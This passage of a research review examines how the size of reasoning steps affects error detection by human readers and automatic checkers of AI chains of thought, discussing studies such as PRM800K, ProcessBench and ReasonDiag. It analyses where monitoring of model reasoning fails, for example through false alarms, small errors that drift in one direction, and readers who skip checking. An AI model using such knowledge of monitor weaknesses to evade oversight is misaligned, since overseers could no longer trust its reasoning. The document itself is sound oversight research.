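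A sudden jump in detection would also require readers to have the same threshold. In the tile problem, one reader may catch the bad conversion in the medium version by comparing the length with the width, while another needs to see "60 ÷ 12 = 6" written out. Detection of even a single error can therefore change gradually across a group of readers. A jump is most plausible for one type of mistake and readers with the same training, so a study that averages over many types of mistakes and readers could miss it.

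Jumps in detection could also come from a reader's decision about whether to check at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Her chance of detecting an error rises smoothly with effort. But her payoff is linear in the share of work she delegates, so she usually does best by delegating everything or nothing. A tiny difference in her ability to check can therefore change how she works.

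The same thing can happen with step size. Suppose the reader of the 120-inference chain decides in advance whether to read it, and catching the error is worth 1,400 seconds of her time. At five inferences per step, she has a 61% chance of catching it, worth about 849 seconds, and reading takes 840. At six, the chance is 55%, worth 768 seconds, and reading takes 800. She therefore reads the first version and accepts the second without reading it. Her chance of catching the error drops from 61% to zero, although it would have dropped only six points if she had read both. Reading only part of the second version wouldn't help, because each step takes more time to read than it is worth.

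Lijo found similar behavior in an experiment with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer how often the drafts contained errors, it tended to check everything or nothing, and it switched near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. The experiment used one language model, so it is weak evidence about people. People with different stakes and abilities would probably switch at different error rates, so their average checking rate would look gradual again.

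*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) claims to prove a phase transition, but doesn't use the term to mean a sudden jump. The paper puts checking on a scale from 0, one verdict per solution, to 1, a verdict on every step. Its theorem gives a computing budget at which the best setting crosses one half. This does not imply a jump, because a setting that rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 also crosses one half. The paper's evidence is also inconsistent with its claim that step-by-step checking is more accurate on both easy and hard problems when the budget is large. In its results for easy problems, step-by-step checking is less accurate, at 87.4% against 89.7%.

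### False alarms

So far we have assumed that the reader never rejects a sound step. Suppose instead that she rejects 2% of sound steps, independently. If she rejects a chain whenever any step looks wrong, her chance of rejecting a sound chain of n steps is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which is 18% for 10 steps, 55% for 40 and 91% for 120. To bring the figure for 120 steps down to 18%, she would have to reject only about 0.17% of sound steps.

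The assumption of a fixed 2% probably makes small steps look worse than they are, since a single multiplication is easier to judge correctly than a paragraph. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested this in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, using language models that approve an agent's planned actions. They paired each flawed plan with a sound one that differed in one action. When the main checker, Llama 3.3 70B, reviewed two actions at once, it caught 80% of flawed plans and rejected 19% of sound ones. When it reviewed eight at once, it caught 97% of flawed plans but rejected 94% of sound ones. If separate verdicts were independent, reviewing eight sound actions in pairs would produce at least one false rejection about 58% of the time, well below 94%.

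All six checkers distinguished flawed plans from sound ones best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. They did worse on longer reviews in large part because the agent had not yet carried out the earlier actions, so the checkers could not see the results. People reading a finished chain usually have those results, so the effect may be smaller for them.

False alarms matter less if the reader can reread suspicious steps before deciding whether to reject a chain. In a chain of 120 sound steps, she would flag 2.4 on average and could reread them in 36 seconds. If her second judgment were independent of her first and she rejected the chain only when a step failed both times, her chance of rejecting it would fall from 91% to about 5%. She would also miss more errors, since her chance of catching one in a single-inference step would fall from 90% to 82%. In practice, the two judgments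 may not be independent, because someone who misreads a step once may well misread it again.

*E-valuator* (2025) describes a more formal remedy for automatic checkers. The method combines a checker's scores as an agent works and raises an alarm only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, set to limit false alarms over the whole run. A similar rule for human readers would need a record of how suspicious each step looked, because a yes-or-no judgment discards weaker doubts.

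### Drift that no single step reveals

Suppose a model estimates the cost of a project in 40 steps, each of which overstates the cost by 2%. A reader might accept any one of these errors as reasonable rounding. Together, the errors multiply the estimate by 1.02<sup>40</sup>, or about 2.2. A reader who tolerates errors of 2% will not catch this by checking each step on its own.

The errors add up because they are all in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to overstate or understate the cost by 2%, the final estimate would typically be off by about 13%. A reader looking for drift therefore has to check whether the small errors share a direction, which she can't tell from one step.

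Smaller steps make this kind of drift harder to see. If the model splits each step into three, each new step overstates the cost by only about 0.7%. The drift is easier to see in larger units, since ten original steps together overstate the cost by 22%. A reader who tolerates errors of up to 5% could notice the problem in a unit of three original steps.

To do so, she needs to know roughly what the stretch should produce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference, such as a goal, plan or policy, and proposes measuring the distance from that reference. The paper distinguishes drift from repeated exposure, in which a longer task offers more opportunities for an error. Counting the errors in individual steps measures exposure and can miss drift completely.

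A reader who wants to catch both local errors and drift could judge small steps and also compare the result with the original question or an independent estimate, but this leaves less time for reading the steps. If the reader of the 120-inference chain spends 100 of her 1,000 seconds on the comparison, her best detection rate for the local error falls from 74% to 67%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common drift is and how often the comparison reveals it.

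### What a real study would have to measure

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to measure the following quantities for the same reasoning at several step sizes.

| Assumption | What to measure |
|---|---|
| One error, equally likely anywhere | How many errors real chains contain, and where |
| 10 seconds per step and 5 per inference | Reading time for steps of different sizes, including the time needed to learn the context |
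| e<sup>−0.1s</sup> | How often readers catch errors in the steps they read, separately for each type of error and reader |
| Reading in order until time runs out | What readers skip or skim when they are short of time |
| No fatigue | How detection changes with the number of steps already read |
| 2% false alarms per step | How often readers reject sound steps of each size, and whether they repeat the mistake on rereading |
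| 2% overstatement per step | The smallest departure that readers notice, in single steps and in longer stretches |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends related measurements for people who oversee AI-built software, including the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time and the median review time compared with the time available. Planted faults are useful because the researchers know where they are, but they may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes models make naturally.

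A large jump in the detection rate would be much easier to find than the exact best step size. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 20 independent judgments of flawed chains at each step size to distinguish detection rates of 45% and 85%. They would need about 650 at each size to distinguish the 74% rate at three inferences per step from the 67% rate at four.

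## Experiments with human readers

Zhou and colleagues, whose study supplied the tile problem, also measured how often people catch errors and how long they take. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds. The remaining 125 each checked ten solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Nine solutions each contained a different type of planted error, and one was correct. The students had no time limit.

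The study shows how well people check short, simple reasoning when they are not under time pressure, but it did not vary the size of the written steps.

### Planted errors in four displays

To keep the reasoning the same in every display, the researchers had a language model label the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution. A model then put the labeled solution into a fixed template for each display.

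| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named correctly | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked nodes | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Undergraduates who read the solutions as plain text misjudged about a quarter of them and failed to name the faulty step about a third of the time, even though the problems were written for schoolchildren and no solution had more than seven steps. The diagram improved accuracy by 19 percentage points for finding the faulty step and by 12 for judging whether a solution was correct. Students who used it could apparently locate almost every error they noticed, while some of those with plain text sensed that a solution was wrong without knowing where.

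The first column of percentages can be misleading, because a student who rejected every solution without reading it would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than the average in any of the four groups. A display could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Localization is a more reliable measure, since someone guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

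The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. That gives about 31 judgments of sound reasoning per display. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they worried would tire students. But students spent about a minute on each solution, so 18 would have taken roughly 18 minutes, less than the 20 to 30 minutes the researchers had planned for ten.

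The paper's statistics also contain errors. The paper uses a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the students and checks whether the ranks differ between groups. It reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for overall judgment, localization and time. Three different measures would almost never agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these values are probably copying mistakes. One of the follow-up comparisons for localization, U = 300.8, can't be right, because U is always a whole or half number.

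The main finding probably holds. In every follow-up test comparing an interactive display with plain text, readers did better with the interactive display at both judgment and localization. The evidence is strongest for the diagram and only just significant for the highlighted text, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.045. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another in overall judgment. None of the follow-up comparisons of time was significant, so the few seconds saved may be due to chance.

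The cause of the improvement is less clear. All three interactive displays put the problem beside the solution, summarized its key numbers and gave each variable its own color, any of which could have helped. Showing one step at a time may not have been the main cause, because the pseudo-code display didn't do this and students who used it scored about as well as those who read highlighted text. The summary seems at least as likely an explanation. It keeps the question in view, which also helps readers notice when a solution drifts from the question, as in the boxed tiles example.

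The diagram may also have changed the size of the steps that readers saw. It gave each intermediate value its own node, so a written step with two calculations could have appeared as two nodes. If that happened often, the diagram's advantage would come partly from smaller steps and partly from their arrangement, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

One of the nine types of planted error was a missing step, which is the most relevant to step size because the reader has to make a larger jump between the steps on either side. The others included miscalculations, wrong unit conversions, invented facts and steps that contradicted earlier ones. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ significantly between displays for any type of error, including missing steps. They conclude that interactive displays help across types of error, because these displays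 tended to score higher on most of them.

Each student saw one error of each type, so there were only about 31 judgments per type and display, too few to support much of a conclusion either way. With groups that small, a real improvement from 73.5% to 85.6% would reach significance only about one time in five. A diagram could help a great deal with wrong units and not at all with missing steps, and this test would probably not detect the difference. A diagram might make a missing step more noticeable, because an arrow would join two values with no operation to explain it, but the reader would still have to work out the missing inference.

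The undergraduates could also have solved any of these problems without help, and some may have done so before looking at the steps. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice by comparing the students to code reviewers, who check other people's work. The comparison holds as long as reviewers understand the material as well as these students did. A reader who couldn't solve the problem would depend much more on the written steps, and their size would probably matter more.

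### Reading a long trace at two sizes

Real traces are often far longer than seven steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool for reading traces that run from dozens of steps to more than a hundred. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. They chose experienced users because most people have no established way of inspecting traces, which the main commercial products summarize or hide. Each user tried to understand a trace that contained errors, find the faulty steps and explain what had gone wrong.

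Many readers found the trace too long, repetitive and poorly organized. Several couldn't connect premises to conclusions, especially where the model went back to correct itself, and one complained of abrupt jumps between statements. Asking the model for more text would make the trace even longer without necessarily supplying the missing connections.

The users also looked for errors in different places. One first checked whether the overall plan made sense, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked where the model kept repeating itself. These strategies call for different step sizes, because judging a plan requires seeing a paragraph or more at once, while checking a result requires seeing the line that produced it.

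ReasonDiag therefore shows the same trace at more than one step size. It treats each sentence as a step, and a language model sorts the sentences into nested sections, each with a short summary. Readers can skim the summaries, open a section and click on a sentence to see which earlier sentences it depends on. They can also read the original text, sentence by sentence or grouped into sections.

The tool also identifies which sentences contain something to check. In 13 traces that the researchers annotated, only 1,171 of 2,030 sentences (58%) contained a verifiable claim. The rest included statements such as what the model would try next. If readers had to judge every sentence, more than 40% of their verdicts would be on sentences with nothing to verify.

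Two case studies show how readers used these views. In one, a mathematics student examined a 97-step trace that worked through a calculation digit by digit. The tool marked the final answer as affected by an earlier error, and she followed the links back to its source. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands, but then did not reduce the thousands digit. She had to compare the calculation with an earlier sentence to see this, since neither looks wrong alone.

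The other reader, a doctoral student in machine learning, checked a question about a baseball player's statistics from 1977. The trace first gave some figures with remarks such as "I'm not sure", but later treated the figures as established facts, although the model had found no new evidence. He also noticed that the model had gathered information about one player, Roy White, for a comparison it never made. Both problems are hard to catch one sentence at a time. He found them by following a claim, or a line of inquiry, through the trace.

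Sixteen people, including these two, tried the tool on the same two traces and rated it on a seven-point scale. They gave it 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than plain text, but no comparison group read plain text, and the interview results are ratings and comments, not counts of errors found. The ratings show that people liked the tool, but not how many more errors, if any, it helped them catch.

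Some participants struggled with the diagram when many lines crossed. The tool split the trace into sentences and marked the suspicious ones, but participants still had to work out why a marked step was wrong, which one said took a fair amount of reasoning. The researchers found that participants could diagnose a wrong fact immediately when the tool supplied evidence against it, but subtle errors of logic took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject.

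The red marks were also often wrong. On average, the automatic checker behind ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in each test trace, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. About 44% of the false alarms came from the checker misjudging an early step and then flagging later steps that relied on it. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a reader can dismiss them, whereas she may have to search the whole trace for an error the checker misses. That is reasonable if readers do dismiss false alarms, but the interviews did not measure how often participants overruled a mistaken flag or accepted it because it was red.

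After building the tool, the researchers concluded that a fixed step size was part of the problem. Giving every simple operation its own node cluttered the display without adding much information. They plan to merge simple operations into larger units and keep small steps only where the reasoning branches, since a reader is likely to need the detail there.

### Guessing which step mattered

ReasonDiag draws its links between steps with the help of a language model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* tested whether people can identify such links themselves, but it used a different definition, in which an earlier sentence influenced a later one if deleting the earlier sentence changed what the model wrote at the later point.

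To find these influences, the researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write the target sentence again. They removed randomness from the model's output so that only the deletion could change the sentence. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the cases with clearly high or clearly low scores.

The researchers then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 native English speakers with university degrees, recruited online. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the changed target would begin. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving GSM8K problems.

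Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best score was 48%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did people who had seen reasoning traces before. Spending longer on a question didn't help. Accuracy was 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on those from Qwen3.

Agreement among participants was not a good guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but 25 questions can produce only 40% or 44%.)

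One problem shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it, the model instead starts to write what it should find first. Another marked sentence restates the problem, including the 60 meters, and looks like the obvious choice. Deleting it makes no such difference, perhaps because the question still contains the 60 meters.

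This result doesn't show that people are bad at finding errors. People who check reasoning for errors usually ask whether a sentence follows from what came before, and the restated distance does support the target sentence even if it didn't prompt the model to write it. A reader could be very bad at predicting what the model would write after a deletion and still notice that 60 ÷ 12 is not 6. The models also answered all the problems in this experiment correctly, so participants had no wrong answers to explain.

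It does count against using the text to work out how the model reached its answer. Suppose a reader finds a bad decision and wants to know which earlier step led to it. If she chooses the step that seems to justify the decision, she may well choose one whose removal would not have changed it. She could make the same mistake when deciding which steps the answer depends on.

A much smaller study in *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a more encouraging result. The paper presents a training method that looks for the critical step in a solution. A model continues from each step several times to estimate how often it reaches the correct answer, and the critical step is the one that raises this estimate most over the previous step. The researchers showed 50 college students five solutions, each with four marked steps, one chosen by the method and three at random, and asked which step was most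 critical for the final answer.

On average, 66% of the students agreed with the method, with a range of 44% to 88% across the problems. This is compatible with the earlier result because Yu and colleagues asked about influence on the final answer, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by an important step, and their units were lines rather than sentences. The random alternatives may also have been easy to rule out, and five problems are too few to show how often people would agree with the method in general.

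If the result holds up, a reader who doesn't have time to check everything could pick out the steps on which the answer seems to depend and examine those closely. But the critical step is not necessarily wrong, and the students did not have to find an error. Someone would still need to test whether readers who choose their own steps catch more errors than readers who work through the chain in order.

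Unit size might explain part of the difference between the two studies. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* used only single sentences and acknowledges that the results might differ with steps of another size. Many sentences in its traces are remarks like "Okay, let's see", so it is not surprising that people misjudge what would happen without them. It would be more natural to call a paragraph important if it contained the remark, the restated facts and a calculation. Larger units might therefore help readers judge a step's influence, even if readers would be more likely to miss a false multiplication.

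### One complex line or several simple ones

Two earlier experiments by researchers at Harvard and Google Brain came closer to varying step size itself. They used lists of if-then rules rather than chains of thought, and the researchers wrote the rules to resemble the output of a machine learning system. The rules specified which food or medicine suited an imaginary alien in various situations. Participants had no prior knowledge of the alien, so they had to rely on the rules.

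*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants saw a situation, a set of rules and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. The rules took up two, six or ten lines, and the length of each line's conclusion also varied. Almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms.

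Some questions tested whether to split a rule. Suppose an alien wants vegetables whenever it is checking the news or coughing. This can be written in one line, or in two, where the first defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and the second states that a windy alien wants vegetables. The split version has one more line, but its lines are shorter and it leads to the same recommendation.

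Narayanan and colleagues expected the separate definition to save time compared with long clauses, but participants seemed to prefer one complex line to several simpler ones, each defining a concept for the next. This is probably because the reader has to check whether the alien is coughing in either version, but with the separate definition she must also remember what "windy" means and find the line that uses it. This is a small example of the extra time needed to start a new step, which the time-limit calculation set at 10 seconds.

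Readers' preferences are weaker evidence than their accuracy, and readers may not prefer the format they are most accurate with. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students most wanted to use the highlighted text for studying mathematics, although scores for finding errors were highest with the diagram. Similarly, people who prefer a single complex line might still make more mistakes with it.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks, in which participants predicted a recommendation from the rules or decided whether changing one fact about the situation would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and how hard each explanation was to use. Newly defined concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar for all three tasks and for both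 food and medicine.

That consistency suggests the burden of an extra concept doesn't depend much on what the reader is doing with the explanation. How familiar the concept is may matter a good deal. Participants had to learn "windy" as a strange name for coughing or checking the news. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes helped them predict a program's output faster. The width of a floor in feet is closer to this kind of concept. A reader already knows what it means and can compare it with the length, so a step can usefully end there.

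Both papers also mention George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be large if the reader recognizes it, so this doesn't by itself limit the number of steps. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, an engineer might hold a standard formula as one item where a beginner needs five. Limited working memory is therefore a reason to end steps at results the reader recognizes, but it doesn't determine one step size for everyone.

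Of the experiments here, these comparisons come closest to changing step size while keeping the reasoning the same. But they don't test whether readers can find faulty inferences, which matters most for oversight. The rules were correct by definition, so participants were looking only for a mismatch between the rules and a recommendation. Zhou and colleagues planted faulty inferences but kept the written steps the same. None of the experiments gave readers the same error inside steps of two, five and ten elementary inferences and measured how often they caught it. These studies therefore don't test the assumption that detection declines as steps grow, or the possibility of a sudden jump. For now, the closest human evidence on how much to check at once comes from fields such as tutoring, proof reading and code review.

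Smaller steps could also make people read less critically. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study of medical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short or absent explanations avoided this but lowered trust. Detail is not the same as step size, but a chain that spells out every multiplication may look careful, and readers impressed by that may check each line less closely. Detection could then fall as steps get smaller, even for a reader with unlimited time, although in the calculation such a reader always did best with the smallest steps.

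## How datasets and automatic checkers divide reasoning

Most human verdicts on reasoning steps come from projects that train or test automatic checkers, not from studies of readers. The teams running these projects had to define a step before anyone could judge one. Their definitions vary considerably, and a few teams have measured the effect of dividing the reasoning differently.

### PRM800K and the first wrong line

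The best-known collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It holds about 800,000 human verdicts on steps from 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used it to train a process reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). To make the steps easy to separate, they first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line, so each line of its output counted as one step.

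Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Under the instructions, a neutral step is correct and reasonable in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. These rules limit step size, because a step that jumps too far to be easily verified should count as negative even if it is true. The limit is loose, since each labeler decides what is easy. The paper's main text also describes the neutral label differently, as a way to handle ambiguous steps such as subtly misleading ones, so labelers may not have applied the limit strictly.

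The dataset includes a 16-step solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Nearly every step is a single sentence. The first two state the goal and a plan, and the labeler marked both neutral. The third gives 200,000 as 2<sup>9</sup> × 5<sup>4</sup>, but the correct factorization is 2<sup>6</sup> × 5<sup>5</sup>. The labeler marked it negative, rated four alternative versions of the same step, and stopped, so the other 13 steps have no ratings. Eleven of them are sound and don't depend on the mistake, because they factor 20! and explain how to compare the two factorizations. The last two use the false factorization, so the result is 320,000 instead of 40,000.

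Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. They also argue that labeling this way takes similar effort to outcome supervision, since a person who can't look up the answer has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong.

In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labelers continued solutions past bad steps. They judged several candidates for each next step, could write their own if all were bad, and continued from an acceptable one. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". This problem with small steps is visible in a long run of neutral labels, but not in any single label.

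### Multiplying scores penalizes small steps

The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues scored each one by multiplying its step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct.

Multiplying the step scores makes a solution's score depend on the number of steps. If every step scores 0.98, a solution divided into 10 steps gets 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 0.82, and one divided into 40 steps gets 0.45, even if the text is the same.

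Perfectly calibrated probabilities would remove this bias, because smaller steps would score higher. The bias appears when scores don't rise enough as steps get smaller, and a checker is unlikely to learn how much to raise them from training examples that are all divided into steps the same way.

Other ways of combining the scores also have problems. The table compares three of these methods on invented solutions in which each sound step scores 0.98 and a doubtful step scores 0.60.

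| Solution | Product | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound steps | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40 sound steps | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 9 sound steps and 1 doubtful | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 39 sound steps and 1 doubtful | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The product ranks the sound solution with 40 steps below the doubtful one with 10. The geometric mean corrects for length, but one doubtful step among 39 good ones barely lowers it. The lowest step score looks best here only because the sound steps all score exactly 0.98. Real scores vary, so a solution with more steps is more likely to have one that scores low by chance.

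Lightman and colleagues tried both the product of the step scores and the lowest step score, and got their best results from the product with neutral steps counted as positive. With this method, the checker picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The bias probably did little harm here because one model wrote all the solutions in one trained format, and the checker only ranked solutions to the same problem. It would matter more when comparing models that write steps of different sizes.

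### ProcessBench evens out the steps

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests checkers on 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. The checker has to name the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a solution gets x = 2 when x should be 3, the next lines may follow the rules of algebra and still use the wrong number.

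Zheng and colleagues couldn't rely on the blank lines in the solutions to mark the steps. Some models inserted so many that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others put several pieces of logic in one paragraph. The researchers worried that human annotators could not apply a common standard to such uneven steps. They removed every line break and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones without changing the words. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer changed. The reformatted solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on the difficulty of the problems.

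These steps are logically complete, but they aren't small. In one example, the task is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. The next step restates the goal, uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), applies it to 208° and simplifies the result to cos(−28°). The two sides of the identity actually have opposite signs, so the error leads towards 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. A checker gets full marks for naming this step, even if it hasn't found the false identity within it.

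The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators initially judged each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more judged it, until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of solutions that never received three matching verdicts.

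Even among the solutions that were kept, the experts often disagreed about where an error began. For flawed solutions, the first three experts agreed 67% of the time on school arithmetic problems and 48% of the time on Omni-MATH, the set with the lowest agreement. They agreed much more often that a solution was entirely sound, at 96% for the arithmetic problems and 80% for Omni-MATH. Some of this gap is expected, because an error could be placed at any of several steps. Still, locating an error can be uncertain even for experts who have short solutions and a reference.

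The rule for dropping solutions probably also changed the mix of errors in ProcessBench. Experts can readily agree on the location of a single false identity, but drift often has no single wrong step, so solutions that contain it are more likely to be dropped. ProcessBench may therefore contain less drift than the original solutions, and a good score on it is mostly evidence of the ability to find local errors.

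The labels also help replace two invented numbers in the calculation with 120 inferences. Many first errors came early, for instance in the first four steps of school arithmetic solutions, though those solutions averaged only five steps. The share of solutions that were flawed despite a correct final answer was 3.5% for school arithmetic and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, so a reader who checked only the answers to the hardest problems would accept a lot of bad reasoning.

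In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested five existing process reward models, which scored poorly, averaging between 27 and 42 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. A model of similar size that they trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that they asked to review each solution, scored 87.9. These figures are old, but researchers still use the test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that its checker scores below 0.5, and finds that training on real step labels remains particularly important for locating errors.

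### Steps after the first error

Projects also differ in how they handle the steps after the first mistake. For *AutoPRM* (2024), human annotators found the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect. In the greatest common factor problem, this rule would train a checker to treat eleven sound steps about 20! as wrong. PRM800K avoids these false labels by leaving out the steps after the first mistake.

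Neither approach suits reasoning models, which often make a mistake, notice it and correct it. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three existing checkers on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Every step was correct in the first set, while each solution in the second contained an error that the model had then fixed. The best checker accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatically generated labels, accepted 79% of the first and 27% of the second. A person might reasonably treat a corrected mistake as harmless, but most of these checkers were trained on data in which mistakes were hardly ever corrected.

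Yang and colleagues use two rules to label the steps after an error. A step that builds on the error is incorrect, and a step that corrects it or starts a new approach without errors is correct. The rules handle recovery well, but they don't cover the eleven steps about 20!, which neither build on the false factorization nor correct it. Whoever applies the rules has to decide how to label those steps.

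Labels after the first error helped a little. On 500 mathematics problems, the checker chose among eight candidate solutions. It picked a correct one 78.6% of the time when trained on labels for whole solutions, and 76.4% when the labels for the same solutions stopped at the first error. When Yang and colleagues added more solutions truncated at the first error, to equalize the amount of training signal, the difference nearly vanished, and it sometimes reversed when the checker had more candidates to choose from. The benefit seems to come mainly from having more labels per solution.

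To apply these rules, they had to cut long traces into steps. They decided against splitting at blank lines because this broke up connected thoughts and produced too many steps to label. Like Zheng and colleagues, they removed the line breaks and had language models choose new boundaries. They told the models to keep related ideas together, make each step a distinct piece of reasoning, and control the number and length of steps. Yang and colleagues then trained a model on about 2,000 traces cut this way, so that it would write its own reasoning in such steps.

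The resulting steps are very large. Solutions to school arithmetic problems average 2,339 tokens in 6.9 steps, or about 340 tokens per step. Solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult math competition for American high school students, average 12,908 tokens in 25.8 steps, or 500 tokens per step. The checker gives a single pass-or-fail verdict on what may be a few hundred words of reasoning, including false starts. That may be fine for choosing between solutions, but a person told that one of these steps was wrong would still have a lot of text to search for the error.

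Yang and colleagues also compared two simple cutting rules on traces from a different model. One rule cut at blank lines. The other cut at words that signal reconsideration, then merged short pieces. For each of 30 AIME problems, the checker chose among ten solutions, of which at most two were correct. It succeeded on 50% of problems with the first rule and 53% with the second, a difference of one problem. One rival checker did better by one problem with the second rule, one did worse by one, and one did equally well with both. These results suggest that the choice of rule doesn't make a large difference when picking answers, and they give no evidence that either rule is better.

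### Paragraphs or sentences

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what changes when reasoning is divided into smaller steps, although the project wasn't looking for errors. It classified the steps in long traces by the kind of thinking they contain, using seventeen categories such as deducing a result, organizing information, proposing a hypothesis or checking earlier work. A step could belong to more than one category.

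They counted each paragraph as a step. In their corpus, 82.2% of paragraphs contained one kind of thinking, about 16% contained two and 2% contained more. To see whether the choice of unit mattered, they then split 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences instead.

| Cut | Units per trace | Units with one kind of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 111.7 | 73.2% |
| Sentences | 182.3 | 89.0% |

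Sentences were less likely than paragraphs to mix categories, but there were 1.63 times as many of them to label. The number of mixed units per trace fell from about 30 to 20, while the total rose by about 71, so an annotator would judge about seven extra units for each mixed one eliminated. Chen and colleagues conclude that paragraphs are a practical balance. That seems right for their purpose, since the overall mix of categories changed only modestly. The largest change was a rise of about six percentage points in the share of deduction, because splitting by sentence counts every line of a long derivation separately.

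The exact percentages may be unreliable. Paragraphs in the sample were less pure than those in the whole corpus (73.2% against 82.2%), so the 100 traces may not be typical. A language model assigned most of the labels in the corpus. Humans, all of them authors of the paper, labeled the rest by correcting the model's suggestions, which saves time but can pull people towards the suggested answer.

A step that uses only one kind of thinking can still contain many inferences. For example, a paragraph of ten multiplications is pure deduction, and splitting it into sentences would not change that, but it would make errors much easier to find. Mixing kinds of thinking in one step causes a different problem, because the reader may have to give a single verdict on both a calculation and a plan.

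Data from the same project show that multiplying step scores would work badly on current traces. Chen and colleagues also examined MiniMax-M2, a newer model that solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-R1 and wrote an average of 431 paragraphs per trace, compared with 139 for DeepSeek-R1. If each paragraph scored 0.98, a trace of average length would score 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.0002 for MiniMax-M2. The more accurate model would appear several hundred times less reliable only because it wrote more paragraphs.

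### Steps of varying size

Some researchers don't use one fixed step size. *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) observes that neighboring steps often add little to each other. It merges them into larger steps and then shrinks these in stages, so the checker trains on the same solution divided into steps of several sizes. In principle, this gives the checker the kind of examples it would need to score large and small steps consistently.

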